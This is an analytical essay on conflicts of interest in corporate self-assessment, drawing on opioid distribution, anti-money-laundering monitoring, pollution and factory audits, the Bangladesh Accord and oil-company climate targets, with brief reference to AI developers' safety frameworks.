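# Corporate self-assessment when the warning signs are also the source of revenue

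## How a warning sign can also be what a company sells

Companies routinely judge the risks of their own business. A bank screens its customers for money laundering, a clothing brand sends inspectors to its suppliers' factories, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) tests a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Such a judgement is a self-assessment if the company makes it or chooses and pays someone else to make it. Most self-assessments rely on red flags, which are indicators that call for closer examination or action but are not findings of wrongdoing. Some of these indicators rise when the company is doing well.

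The American trade in prescription opioids is an example. Wholesalers buy painkillers from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies, and some of the pills end up on the black market, so federal rules require every wholesaler to design and run its own system for spotting suspicious orders, including unusually large ones. In 2007 McKesson, one of the three largest wholesalers, shipped an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people. McKesson's own limit was 8,000 a month, and the shipments ran at 36 times that rate, according to *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a House Energy and Commerce Committee staff report on opioid sales in the state.

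McKesson's employees marked the pharmacy for follow-up in May 2007, but the company neither visited it nor suspended supplies until November, and shipped about two million more doses in the meantime. The chief executive, John Hammergren, later told Congress that McKesson should have ended the relationship sooner and that its systems "were not automated enough". That may be the whole explanation, but the account was also large. The pharmacy's purchases in 2006 and 2007 alone made it McKesson's third-largest West Virginia buyer of hydrocodone and oxycodone for the entire period from 2006 to 2017. Wholesalers had to report their sales of controlled drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which in principle provided an outside check. But the DEA used the data mainly to strengthen cases it had already opened, and in 2006 it had two investigators for this kind of crime in the whole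 state.

Most conflicts between safety and profit are simpler than this one. A factory owner who puts off buying a guard for a machine saves money, but the injuries that follow earn nothing, so the owner has no commercial reason to welcome a rising injury count. In Kermit, the same number (pills per day) was good news for a sales manager and bad news for a compliance officer, and both would have read it correctly. The warning sign was strongest at the accounts that would cost the most to close. It also had a possible innocent explanation, because a pharmacy whose legitimate business is growing produces similar figures. Another West Virginia pharmacy asked the wholesaler Cardinal Health for higher limits and cited a competitor's closure as the reason at least three times. The reason was plausible, but Cardinal's documents do not show whether anyone checked it.

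The problem takes three forms, which differ in what the company would have to give up. One is a flagged customer, such as the pharmacy in Kermit. A company can drop that customer and keep the rest of its business, so the cost of acting is usually easy to work out.

The quality that attracts people to a flagged product feature may also hurt some of them. *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks*, a 2020 paper from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), describes this problem on social media and search services. Companies may legitimately design algorithms to promote whatever raises engagement (how often and how long people use the product), because engagement brings in advertising income. The same design also promotes inflammatory and abusive content, even if nobody intended it. Unless a company can identify the people a feature harms, it cannot withdraw the feature from them alone,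 so a fix tends to affect every user and a large part of the revenue.

The third form is a capability flagged as dangerous. An AI model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to the engineers who repair them and to the criminals who exploit them. Its developer can restrict who gets the model or train it to refuse some requests. But customers pay for the same skill that the developer tests for as a danger, so a better model will score higher on those tests and be more useful to customers.

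### Three traditions of self-assessment

Human rights due diligence, ESG reporting and the safety frameworks of AI developers all deal with these situations, but they developed largely separately.

Human rights due diligence is the process by which a company identifies, prevents and accounts for harm to people linked to its business. The main text on this process is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A company following the Principles assesses the harms it may be involved in, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action works and tells outsiders about it. It must consider risks to the people affected as well as to itself, and it cannot offset a failure to respect human rights by doing good elsewhere. It judges the severity of a harm by how grave it is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can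 put it right.

Commercial considerations come in when a company decides how to respond. If a business partner is doing harm and the company cannot change the partner's behaviour, it should consider ending the relationship, but the official commentary acknowledges that this is harder when the relationship is "crucial". Its example is a partner that provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative source exists. This describes a supplier, and a customer who simply pays a great deal does not obviously qualify, though the commentary does list a relationship's importance to the company among the factors to weigh. A company that stays in the relationship should keep working to reduce the harm and accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

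The OHCHR paper, part of a UN project on technology companies called B-Tech, applied the Principles to how companies make money. It drew on work by Shift, a non-profit that advises companies and investors on the Principles. Both OHCHR and Shift divide a business model into three parts. The value proposition is what the company offers and to whom. The value chain is how the company delivers it and whom it relies on. The revenue model, to which Shift now adds the cost structure, is how the company turns a profit. Harm can be built into any of these. OHCHR gives the example of fast fashion, where promising the latest style at a very low price locks brands into buying practices that make it hard for suppliers to guarantee basic labour rights.

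Shift turned the idea into a checklist. An early trial version, *Business Model Red Flags*, had 24 entries, which all begin with the same premise, that the business's commercial success substantially depends on something. An item therefore qualifies only if it is a source of commercial success as well as a risk. The entries include products that harm people when overused, products that harm when misused, and financial or advisory services that enable high-risk clients to cause harm. These correspond fairly closely to the flagged feature, the flagged capability and the flagged customer.

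Shift published the tool in 2021, and it now has 25 flags, according to Shift's *About the Red Flags*. Investors use it too. Bridges Fund Management, for instance, checks each potential investment against the list and looks further where it finds a significant risk. In August 2026 Shift added an "AI and data lens" to 14 of the flags. *Bringing an AI & Data Lens to Business Model Risks to People* summarises the additions. The flag on overused products now covers social media and online games whose makers use AI to increase use. The flag on misuse covers AI for surveillance and military targeting. Another flag concerns speed, since competition pushes AI companies to release products before safeguards are ready. Another concerns sales incentives, for example when a health or finance platform's automated advice favours the platform's income over the patient's or customer's needs.

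Shift says flagged business models "needn't necessarily be abandoned", but the company has to address the risk and its leaders have to answer questions about it. OHCHR agrees, but adds that if a company cannot prevent or reduce the harm within its existing model, it will have to change the model or the features responsible. Allowing companies to keep flagged models on these conditions seems right, because banks, online platforms and makers of anything with a military use would all have at least one flag, and no company would use a tool that required all of them to close. Shift also says that the benefits of AI do not offset harm to people. Still, executives have to decide the hard question of whether the company's countermeasures are good enough, and they know what the company would lose if the answer were no.

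ESG reporting is company disclosure on environmental, social and governance matters. In the European Union it is based on double materiality, which requires a company to report both how it affects people and the environment and how ESG matters affect its finances. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the EU's revised reporting standards, gives the criteria. A company assesses financial effects by combining their likelihood with their size, and harm to people and the environment by combining its likelihood with its severity. For possible human rights harms, severity takes precedence over likelihood. The company may not use good effects to offset bad ones. It may have to disclose an effect on people even if that effect never costs it anything.

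The company carries out this assessment itself, and the 2026 revision gave it more discretion. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), a company may generally judge whole topics from the top down, without assessing each impact. It may also omit information whose disclosure would seriously harm its commercial position. With a few defined exceptions, it "shall not" report information that is not material, whereas an earlier draft only excused it from doing so. If a company concludes that a topic is immaterial, the topic therefore usually stays out of the report. The Brussels Times' *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026) explains that an outside reviewer checks the result only to the standard of "limited assurance", which is less thorough than a full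 audit, and that EU legislators have dropped the option of requiring a stricter check later. The revised standards apply to financial years from January 2027, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*.

AI developers have the youngest tradition of self-assessment. A frontier safety framework is a developer's written policy on testing its most advanced models and on what it does when they prove dangerous. The first appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place or halt. To set a threshold, a developer considers how a model could lead to catastrophe and works out what abilities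 it would need. The most common scenarios are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. The developer then tests its models, ideally in a way that brings out their full ability, and compares the results with the threshold. Nine frameworks set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### A model of the decision

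A little arithmetic shows why a company can assess a risk honestly and still act late. Suppose a firm has to decide whether to keep a flagged customer. Let *p* be the probability that the customer causes harm, *R* the revenue the firm loses by dropping the customer, and *L* the cost the firm itself expects to bear if the harm occurs. *L* includes fines, lawsuits and lost reputation, and it already allows for the chance that nobody traces the harm back to the firm. Keeping the customer brings in *R* and costs *p* × *L* on average. A firm that cares only about money drops the customer when

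*p* × *L* > *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R*/*L*.

The ratio *R*/*L* is the firm's threshold, the degree of suspicion at which it acts. Suppose *R* is $100 and the harm to other people, if it happens, is $500. A firm that must pay for all the harm has an *L* of $500 and acts at 20%. If a regulator instead catches one case in four and imposes a penalty of $420, *L* is $105, and the firm waits until it is about 95% sure. (These numbers are invented, but Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set its threshold for banning suspected fraudulent advertisers at 95%.) If *L* is only $20, the ratio is 5, and the firm never acts because no probability can exceed 1.

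The middle case matters most because nothing about it looks like misconduct from inside the firm. Suppose the firm correctly judges that a customer is 60% likely to cause harm. It expects to pay $63 and earn $100, so it keeps the customer for an expected gain of $37, while other people can expect to lose $300. Nobody has distorted the estimate. A higher *L* would help, but better detection software would not, since the firm already knows the risk.

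So far this is an ordinary conflict of interest, but a special difficulty arises when the warning sign is the size of the order. Suppose the customer doubles its purchases, raising *R* to $200. If *L* stays at $500 because the fine does not depend on volume, the firm's threshold rises from 20% to 40%. The larger order is more suspicious, but the firm must now be twice as suspicious before it will act. If *L* doubles too, the threshold stays at 20%, and the added suspicion makes the firm more likely to act. On this reasoning, penalties that grow with the volume of business are much more effective than flat ones.

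The model also helps to compare the three traditions. Financial materiality under the EU standards is roughly *p* × *L*. The other half of double materiality, like human rights due diligence, replaces *L* with the harm to everyone else and gives precedence to severity, so a grave harm counts even when *p* is small. As written, a capability threshold goes further and leaves out *R*, because it depends on what the AI model can do, regardless of what it might earn. But the people who run and interpret the tests still know what *R* is.

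The model omits several considerations, some of which favour the company. Dropping a customer who would have done no harm hurts that customer, and with a 20% threshold, four out of five customers right at it are innocent. If the customer is a pharmacy, the harm falls on patients in pain. If each innocent customer loses $50 by being dropped, even a firm that cared about everyone equally would wait until the probability of harm reached about 27%, because it would act only when 500*p* exceeds 100 + 50(1 − *p*). A high threshold is therefore not in itself evidence of greed. Dropping a customer may also achieve little if a competitor starts supplying them, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee found wholesalers doing in West Virginia; it called the result a "revolving door". Firms can also take steps short of dropping a customer, such as lowering the customer's limit, visiting the site or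 issuing a warning.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Some harms are irreversible, and $500 is a poor measure of a death. A manager's interests can also differ from the firm's. The manager who keeps the account may collect a bonus this year and leave before the firm is fined, which is presumably why OHCHR lists a review of performance incentives first among the actions executives should take.

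### Where an assessment can bend

The model also treats *p* as given, but employees produce it through a series of choices, and revenue can influence each choice without anyone writing down a falsehood. It can distort an assessment's scope, indicator, threshold and evidence, as well as the response to it. The opioid wholesalers provide examples of most of these distortions, although the House Energy and Commerce Committee itself cautions that case studies from one part of West Virginia do not necessarily reflect how these companies behaved elsewhere. Carelessness would also produce much the same record as self-interest.

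Scope is the choice of what to examine. TD Bank, a large North American bank, excluded most cheques, all domestic automated transfers and many other transaction types from its automated system for detecting money laundering. From January 2018 to April 2024, the system did not cover 92% of the bank's transaction volume, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* puts the unmonitored sum at about $18.3 trillion. Every alert from the remaining 8% could have been accurate, and the system would still have missed any laundering in the rest. The bank's motive was less to protect any particular customer's fees than to follow a policy of flat costs and keep banking convenient.

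A company also decides what counts as a warning sign. The law required wholesalers to report suspicious orders as they discovered them. For years, McKesson instead reported suspicious customers, which it defined as those it had already stopped supplying with controlled drugs. Under that definition, a pharmacy could not become suspicious while McKesson was still selling to it. The company filed no suspicious order reports about any West Virginia pharmacy until August 2013, then filed more than 10,000 over the next four and a half years.

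The company also sets the level at which the indicator triggers action. Between 9 and 23 June 2008, Cardinal Health raised one pharmacy's monthly hydrocodone limit five times, to 155,000 doses, a fifteen-fold increase in two weeks. Its files contain no reason for any of the increases. The new limit stood for almost three years. It was three times the pharmacy's average monthly purchases in 2009 and fourteen times those in 2010. The pharmacy never reached it, so checking its purchases against the limit would have revealed nothing wrong. When Cardinal reassessed the account, it cut the limit to 66,501 doses.

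Thin evidence can bias a company's assessment, and a company that doesn't search for warning signs has no findings to conceal. McKesson's due diligence file on the Kermit pharmacy contained one document, a declaration by the owner that the pharmacy sold only legitimate prescriptions. AmerisourceBergen, another of the three big wholesalers, took on a pharmacy in 2016 although two of the pharmacy's leading opioid prescribers worked a four-hour round trip away. It apparently did not consult public news reports that would have raised concerns about some of the pharmacy's prescribing doctors. The company told the committee that news searches on prescribing doctors were not a standard part of its review of new customers.

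After a company identifies warning signs about a customer, it may end the relationship or keep selling. In 2009 AmerisourceBergen reported 36 suspicious orders from one West Virginia pharmacy in a month, investigated, and ended the relationship. Between 2013 and 2014 it reported 109 suspicious orders from another pharmacy in five months, but continued supplying that pharmacy for nearly a year.

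## Factory inspections in Gujarat and Bangladesh

The opioid wholesalers checked their own customers. Many other companies pay an outside inspector, which looks more independent. But an inspector who hopes for more work has a reason to keep the client happy, and may lose the client by reporting a reading that should warn the public. It is usually hard to tell how far this distorts the findings, because nobody repeats the measurements. Four economists arranged for repeat measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat.

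### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court set up India's first system of third-party environmental audits. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, or risk losing their water and electricity. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and the gases from the boiler chimney, and reported the readings.

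The court had foreseen conflicts of interest, so no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, no team could take on more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants still paid their auditors, and before the experiment began, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. The regulator hardly used them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with the results, but lost. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples.

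In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. They studied all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next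 quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect them. The most striking results were for particles in chimney gases, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit, including 73% with readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of the plants were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

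The repeat measurements did not cluster just below the legal limit as the auditors' figures had, which rules out two innocent explanations. They would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law required, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could already meet. Still, not every invented figure favoured the client, since the colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number slightly under the limit than to measure and document a low one, so the auditors seem to have been saving themselves work as well as protecting their customers.

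Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, though. For particles, auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Several auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. The experiment therefore did not work merely by attracting better auditors. These firms could audit honestly but did so less often when the plant paid them.

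An auditor under the old rules was in much the same position as the earlier model's firm deciding whether to keep a flagged customer. *R* was the future fees the auditor would lose by reporting a violation. *L*, the expected cost of a false report, was small because hardly anyone checked. The new rules raised *L* and brought *R* close to zero, since the fee no longer depended on the plant's goodwill.

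Plants under the new rules also polluted less, although this result is weaker. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been chance. A few plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping those readings shrinks the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also have been chance. The improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, many of which remained above the limit.

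The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power over 70% of the time. For readings of up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported it accurately. Accurate reports changed plants' behavior only where a serious penalty was likely.

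The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the results. Every plant under the new rules got all four, and the sample was too small to test each change on a separate group of plants. The changes also depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract clients despite the random checks. If auditors were assigned at random but paid the old price, they could not afford to take samples. If they were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant.

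Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This is some separate evidence on the effect of the payments, but it is a comparison over time, and something else may have changed at the same moment. A regulator that copied only one part of the rules, such as random assignment, would have no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

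Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), an evaluation funder that supported this study, the regulator approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. 3ie does not list the payments for accuracy among these changes. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that now assigns the auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom. The researchers put the cost of the experimental scheme at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive". They also warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

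India's national audit rules of 2025 follow part of this design. They assign auditors at random and bar those with personal or financial ties to the project, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules leave payment to later central government guidelines. At the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency for the new system. If the guidelines let plants pay their auditors directly, the national scheme will lack one part of the design tested in Gujarat.

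### Who pays for the audit of a clothing factory

Most clothing brands buy from suppliers they do not own, which compete on price and speed. As in OHCHR's example of fast fashion, low prices and quick delivery attract the brand, and through it the shopper, but a supplier can achieve both by holding down wages, forcing overtime or neglecting the building. *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Clean Clothes Campaign, cites a 2016 study by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The study found that 81% of suppliers of textiles, clothing, leather and footwear had sold goods below cost, mainly to secure future orders. When a country raised its minimum wage, only a quarter of buyers were willing to pay more.

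After a series of sweatshop scandals in the 1990s, brands wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers and began to rely on "social audits", in which inspectors visit a factory to check wages, working hours, child labour and basic safety. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied what difference it makes who pays. They used records of 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared different audits of the same supplier so that lasting differences between factories, such as their industry, would not affect the results.

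The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand paid. Teams recorded 4% fewer when they included someone who had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues had expected this, because a returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers or may look again at whatever seemed important last time. They also found that better-trained teams recorded more violations, and that all-male teams recorded fewer than all-female or mixed ones. Yet managers at several auditing companies said they chose teams mainly by availability and language. A few said sending the same person back made the visit quicker and cheaper.

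The 8% difference in the supply-chain study and the 80% in Gujarat measure different things. Nobody rechecked the factories in the supply-chain study, so it shows how many violations auditors reported, not how many they missed. Brands can also have reasons to prefer a clean report, such as needing a cheap order delivered in six weeks. The study therefore compares two payers with a stake in the result, unlike Gujarat's central pool.

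This study was also observational, so factories might really have had fewer violations when they were paying. The researchers' interviews make that less likely, since brands nearly always decided who would pay, apparently without regard to the factory's record. On balance, the study supports the view that payment and familiarity influence auditors, but it probably cannot be used to estimate how much a truly independent inspector would find.

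### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reports that the Italian company RINA had certified the factory three weeks earlier under SA8000, a workplace standard that covers safety. The non-profit Social Accountability International (SAI) created the standard.

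Accounts of the audit differ. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* describes a factory with too few fire exits and bars on all its windows. It adds that SAI's report on the fire acknowledged that the auditors had missed falsified documents and had been unable to enter parts of the factory. Kelly and colleagues write that the auditors had reportedly never visited the building, which is hard to reconcile with SAI's account. RINA replied that photographs taken after the fire, along with the factory's earlier actions, indicated that conditions differed substantially from those its auditors had found about two months before. It said it could not release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot easily check its explanation.

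In 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death and four of the factory's gatekeepers to life in prison. A safety audit could not have predicted arson, but it could have shown whether people could get out. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* argues that the certificate removed any incentive for the owners or their main customer, the German retailer KiK, to make the factory safer. That may be too strong, since both had other reasons to avoid a fire. But a buyer with a certificate can keep ordering without asking further questions, which is part of why the certificate is worth paying for.

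On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed at least 1,134 people. Two of the clothing factories inside had gone through the auditing process of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a large industry scheme, and the process had identified no possible safety risks, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. An Indian affiliate of the German testing company TÜV Rheinland had audited another factory in the building, Phantom Apparels, in June 2012. According to OECD Watch, survivors and campaign groups later complained that the audit report had described the building's construction quality as good.

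The auditing industry replied that it had never promised to inspect the structure. HuffPost's *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings* reports that BSCI's managing director, Lorenz Berzau, said the scheme's auditors were not building engineers and that people should not "expect too much from the social audit". It also quotes a Bangladeshi garment worker as saying that owners usually warned their staff not to criticise the factory to auditors. According to BTW Media's summary of court records in a Canadian case over the collapse, the retailer Loblaw had not expressly asked the company Bureau Veritas to assess the structure in its audits. The courts dismissed the claims on legal grounds, without finding that the building had been safe or that every audit had been adequate.

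The industry's reply is probably a fair defense of the individual auditors, but it does little to defend the auditing system. A brand could collect clean reports on every factory in Rana Plaza and still not know whether the building was structurally sound. TD Bank's monitoring system had a similar weakness. If the TÜV report did praise the construction, the auditors gave an opinion on something that, by the industry's own account, they were not competent to judge.

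Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies run offices called national contact points, which hear complaints outside the courts. The German office received the complaint about TÜV Rheinland in May 2016, according to the OECD, and issued its final statement two years later. Each side saw the statement as a success. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) said that the office had ruled out any joint responsibility by the company. ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018), from a legal group that helped bring the complaint, emphasised the recommendations. The office wanted auditors, brands, factories and unions to discuss how open audit reports should be and whether factory owners should pay for them. By then, an agreement in Bangladesh had dealt with both questions.

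### The Bangladesh Accord

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is dated 13 May, less than three weeks after the collapse. It was a five-year contract between clothing companies, 222 of which eventually signed, and trade unions, including the global federations IndustriALL and UNI. Earlier codes of conduct set out what brands expected of their suppliers, but the Accord also placed duties on the brands, which the unions could enforce. A committee with up to three seats each for companies and unions, in equal numbers, and a neutral chair from the ILO had 21 days to decide any dispute. Either side could then take the matter to binding arbitration, and the courts of a company's home country could enforce the award.

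The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for any company, union or factory at the same time. Unless the inspector was plainly dishonest or incompetent, the committee had no right to interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports. A brand could ask the inspector to recognise its own inspection programme, but the inspector's staff still had to visit every factory at least once.

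Companies paid for the Accord in proportion to the volume of clothing they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 each a year. The inspectors' wages therefore still came from the industry. But the money went through a body on which unions held as many seats as companies, so a factory or brand that disliked a report could not switch to a more lenient inspector. In this respect the Accord resembled Gujarat's central pool, although the two developed separately.

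Factory managers, worker representatives and the brands received each report within two weeks of the inspection, and the public could read it, with any repair plan, within six weeks. If the inspector found a severe and immediate danger, the factory's workers and the unions had to be told at once. The inspector also published the names of factories that were slow to make repairs. The Accord's signatories recognised that openness might hurt suppliers who cooperated, and agreed to work on a protocol to protect them. They kept confidential which brand bought from which factory and in what quantity, so readers of the Accord's own publications could identify a dangerous factory but not the brands it supplied.

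Brands had to require their suppliers to complete repairs by a deadline, and had to warn and eventually drop any supplier that refused. This partly solved the "revolving door" problem of the opioid trade, because a factory in Bangladesh that refused repairs stood to lose all of its customers among the signatories, though it could still sell to other buyers. Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. If a factory closed for repairs, brands had to require it to keep paying its workers for up to six months.

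The most unusual clauses dealt with money. Brands had to negotiate terms with their main suppliers that made it "financially feasible" to maintain a safe workplace and pay for repairs. They could do this through the prices they paid, loans, joint investments or direct payments for the building work. They also promised to keep their orders from these suppliers at or above the previous level for two years, as long as the business remained commercially viable. These terms reduced the penalty for having a problem that an inspector could see. Without them, a supplier that reported a weak column would face a repair bill and perhaps lose a customer.

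The unions tested these duties in two arbitration cases at The Hague, according to the law firm Pogust Goodhead (2021). They accused global fashion brands of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs and failing to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. Both cases settled, so no tribunal decided how much a brand would have to pay before repairs counted as feasible.

Wolters Kluwer's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)* noted that some large American retailers, including Wal-Mart and Gap, were missing from the early list of signatories to the Bangladesh safety accord. In July 2013 a group of 17 North American retailers set up a rival programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Akarinohon's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that labour groups complained the Alliance was less strict and contained no binding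 commitment to pay for improvements.

The Accord's inspectors found many hazards that the social audits had missed or never looked for. In a report written after the first agreement expired in 2018, the Clean Clothes Campaign counted more than 100,000 fire, electrical and structural hazards, of which factories had corrected 89%. The same report says that over half of the factories still lacked adequate fire alarms and detection systems, and that 40% had not finished their structural repairs. Both can be true because a missing exit sign and an overloaded column each count as one hazard, and factories presumably made the easy repairs first. The 89% figure is impressive for an industry with this history, but it overstates how much of the danger had been removed, and it comes from a group that strongly supports the Accord.

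The Accord also had gaps in its scope. Factories that received only occasional or small orders from a brand got a limited first inspection, and full treatment only if that inspection revealed a high risk. The programme did not cover boilers until one exploded at a factory called Multifabs, after which the Accord started a pilot scheme to inspect them. TÜV Rheinland had also inspected Multifabs, and Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* criticises the company's report for not mentioning the Accord's public findings about the factory.

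A transitional agreement followed in 2018, under which the signatories planned to hand inspections over to a national agency once a credible one existed. Its 2021 successor remained legally binding and added a simpler, optional arbitration procedure. It also allowed the programme to expand to other countries if studies showed this was feasible, and to cover human rights due diligence more generally, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*.

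The original agreement required terms that made repairs feasible, but it set no minimum price for clothes and did not cover delivery times. The inspector could report on the buildings but had no power to examine contracts. Mark Anner, whose research Kelly and colleagues cite, found that between 2013 and 2018, almost exactly the period the agreement covered, the prices that buyers paid to Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13% and the time allowed to fill an order fell by about 8%. Anner also found that real wages had dropped by more than 6% since a pay rise in December 2013. The figures do not show that the signatories in particular were squeezing their suppliers, and many factories completed their repairs despite the lower prices. But brands were requiring safer buildings while prices for the clothes made in them were falling.

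## Climate targets at oil companies

Most of the emissions an oil company reports come from customers burning what it sells, so it has no repair equivalent to a clothing factory replacing a cracked column and continuing to make the same shirts. These emissions are the warning sign, and they roughly equal sales multiplied by a constant. In the earlier model, *p* is close to 1, because drivers will almost certainly burn the petrol, and *R* is most of the company's revenue. The company still has to decide which emissions to count as its own, how to measure them and how fast to promise to cut them.

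### Counting the emissions

Companies sort their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from their own sites and equipment, such as those from burning gas at a refinery. Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the electricity and heat they buy. Net Zero Tracker, a project that monitors corporate climate pledges, defines Scope 3 as all other indirect emissions along the value chain. For an oil company, these come mainly from customers burning its fuel in vehicles, boilers and power stations. About 90% of Shell's emissions fall into Scope 3, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026).

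The size of a company's reported Scope 3 emissions depends on what it counts. BP's *Progress Update Net Zero Ambition* (2024) puts the company's Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2019 at 54.5 million tonnes. Burning the oil and gas BP extracted that year, excluding its share from the Russian oil company Rosneft, would have released another 361 million tonnes. BP also sells fuel that other companies extract, and the life-cycle emissions of all the energy products it sold came to 1,597 million tonnes, more than four times the figure for its own extraction.

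A climate target can be absolute, limiting the total tonnes emitted, or intensity-based, limiting the average emissions per unit of energy sold. Suppose a firm sells 100 units of oil energy, which cause 100 tonnes of emissions. Later it sells 105 units of oil energy and 25 units of renewable power, which we assume for simplicity causes no emissions. Its emissions have risen by 5%, to 105 tonnes, but its intensity has fallen by 19%, from 1 tonne per unit to 105/130, or about 0.81. The firm has met a target to cut intensity by 15% while selling more oil than before. If it had instead halved its oil sales and added no renewable power, its emissions would have halved but its intensity would not have changed.

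Intensity targets are defensible because if those 25 units replace coal power that another company would have sold, world emissions may fall even though the firm's own emissions rise. Absolute targets also have a weakness, since a company can meet one by selling an oilfield to a buyer who keeps pumping. BP reports that its Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2025 were 37% below the 2019 level, a fall of about 20 million tonnes. It attributes 18 million tonnes of reductions to businesses it sold and 5.7 million to its own efforts to cut emissions, while new projects added some back.

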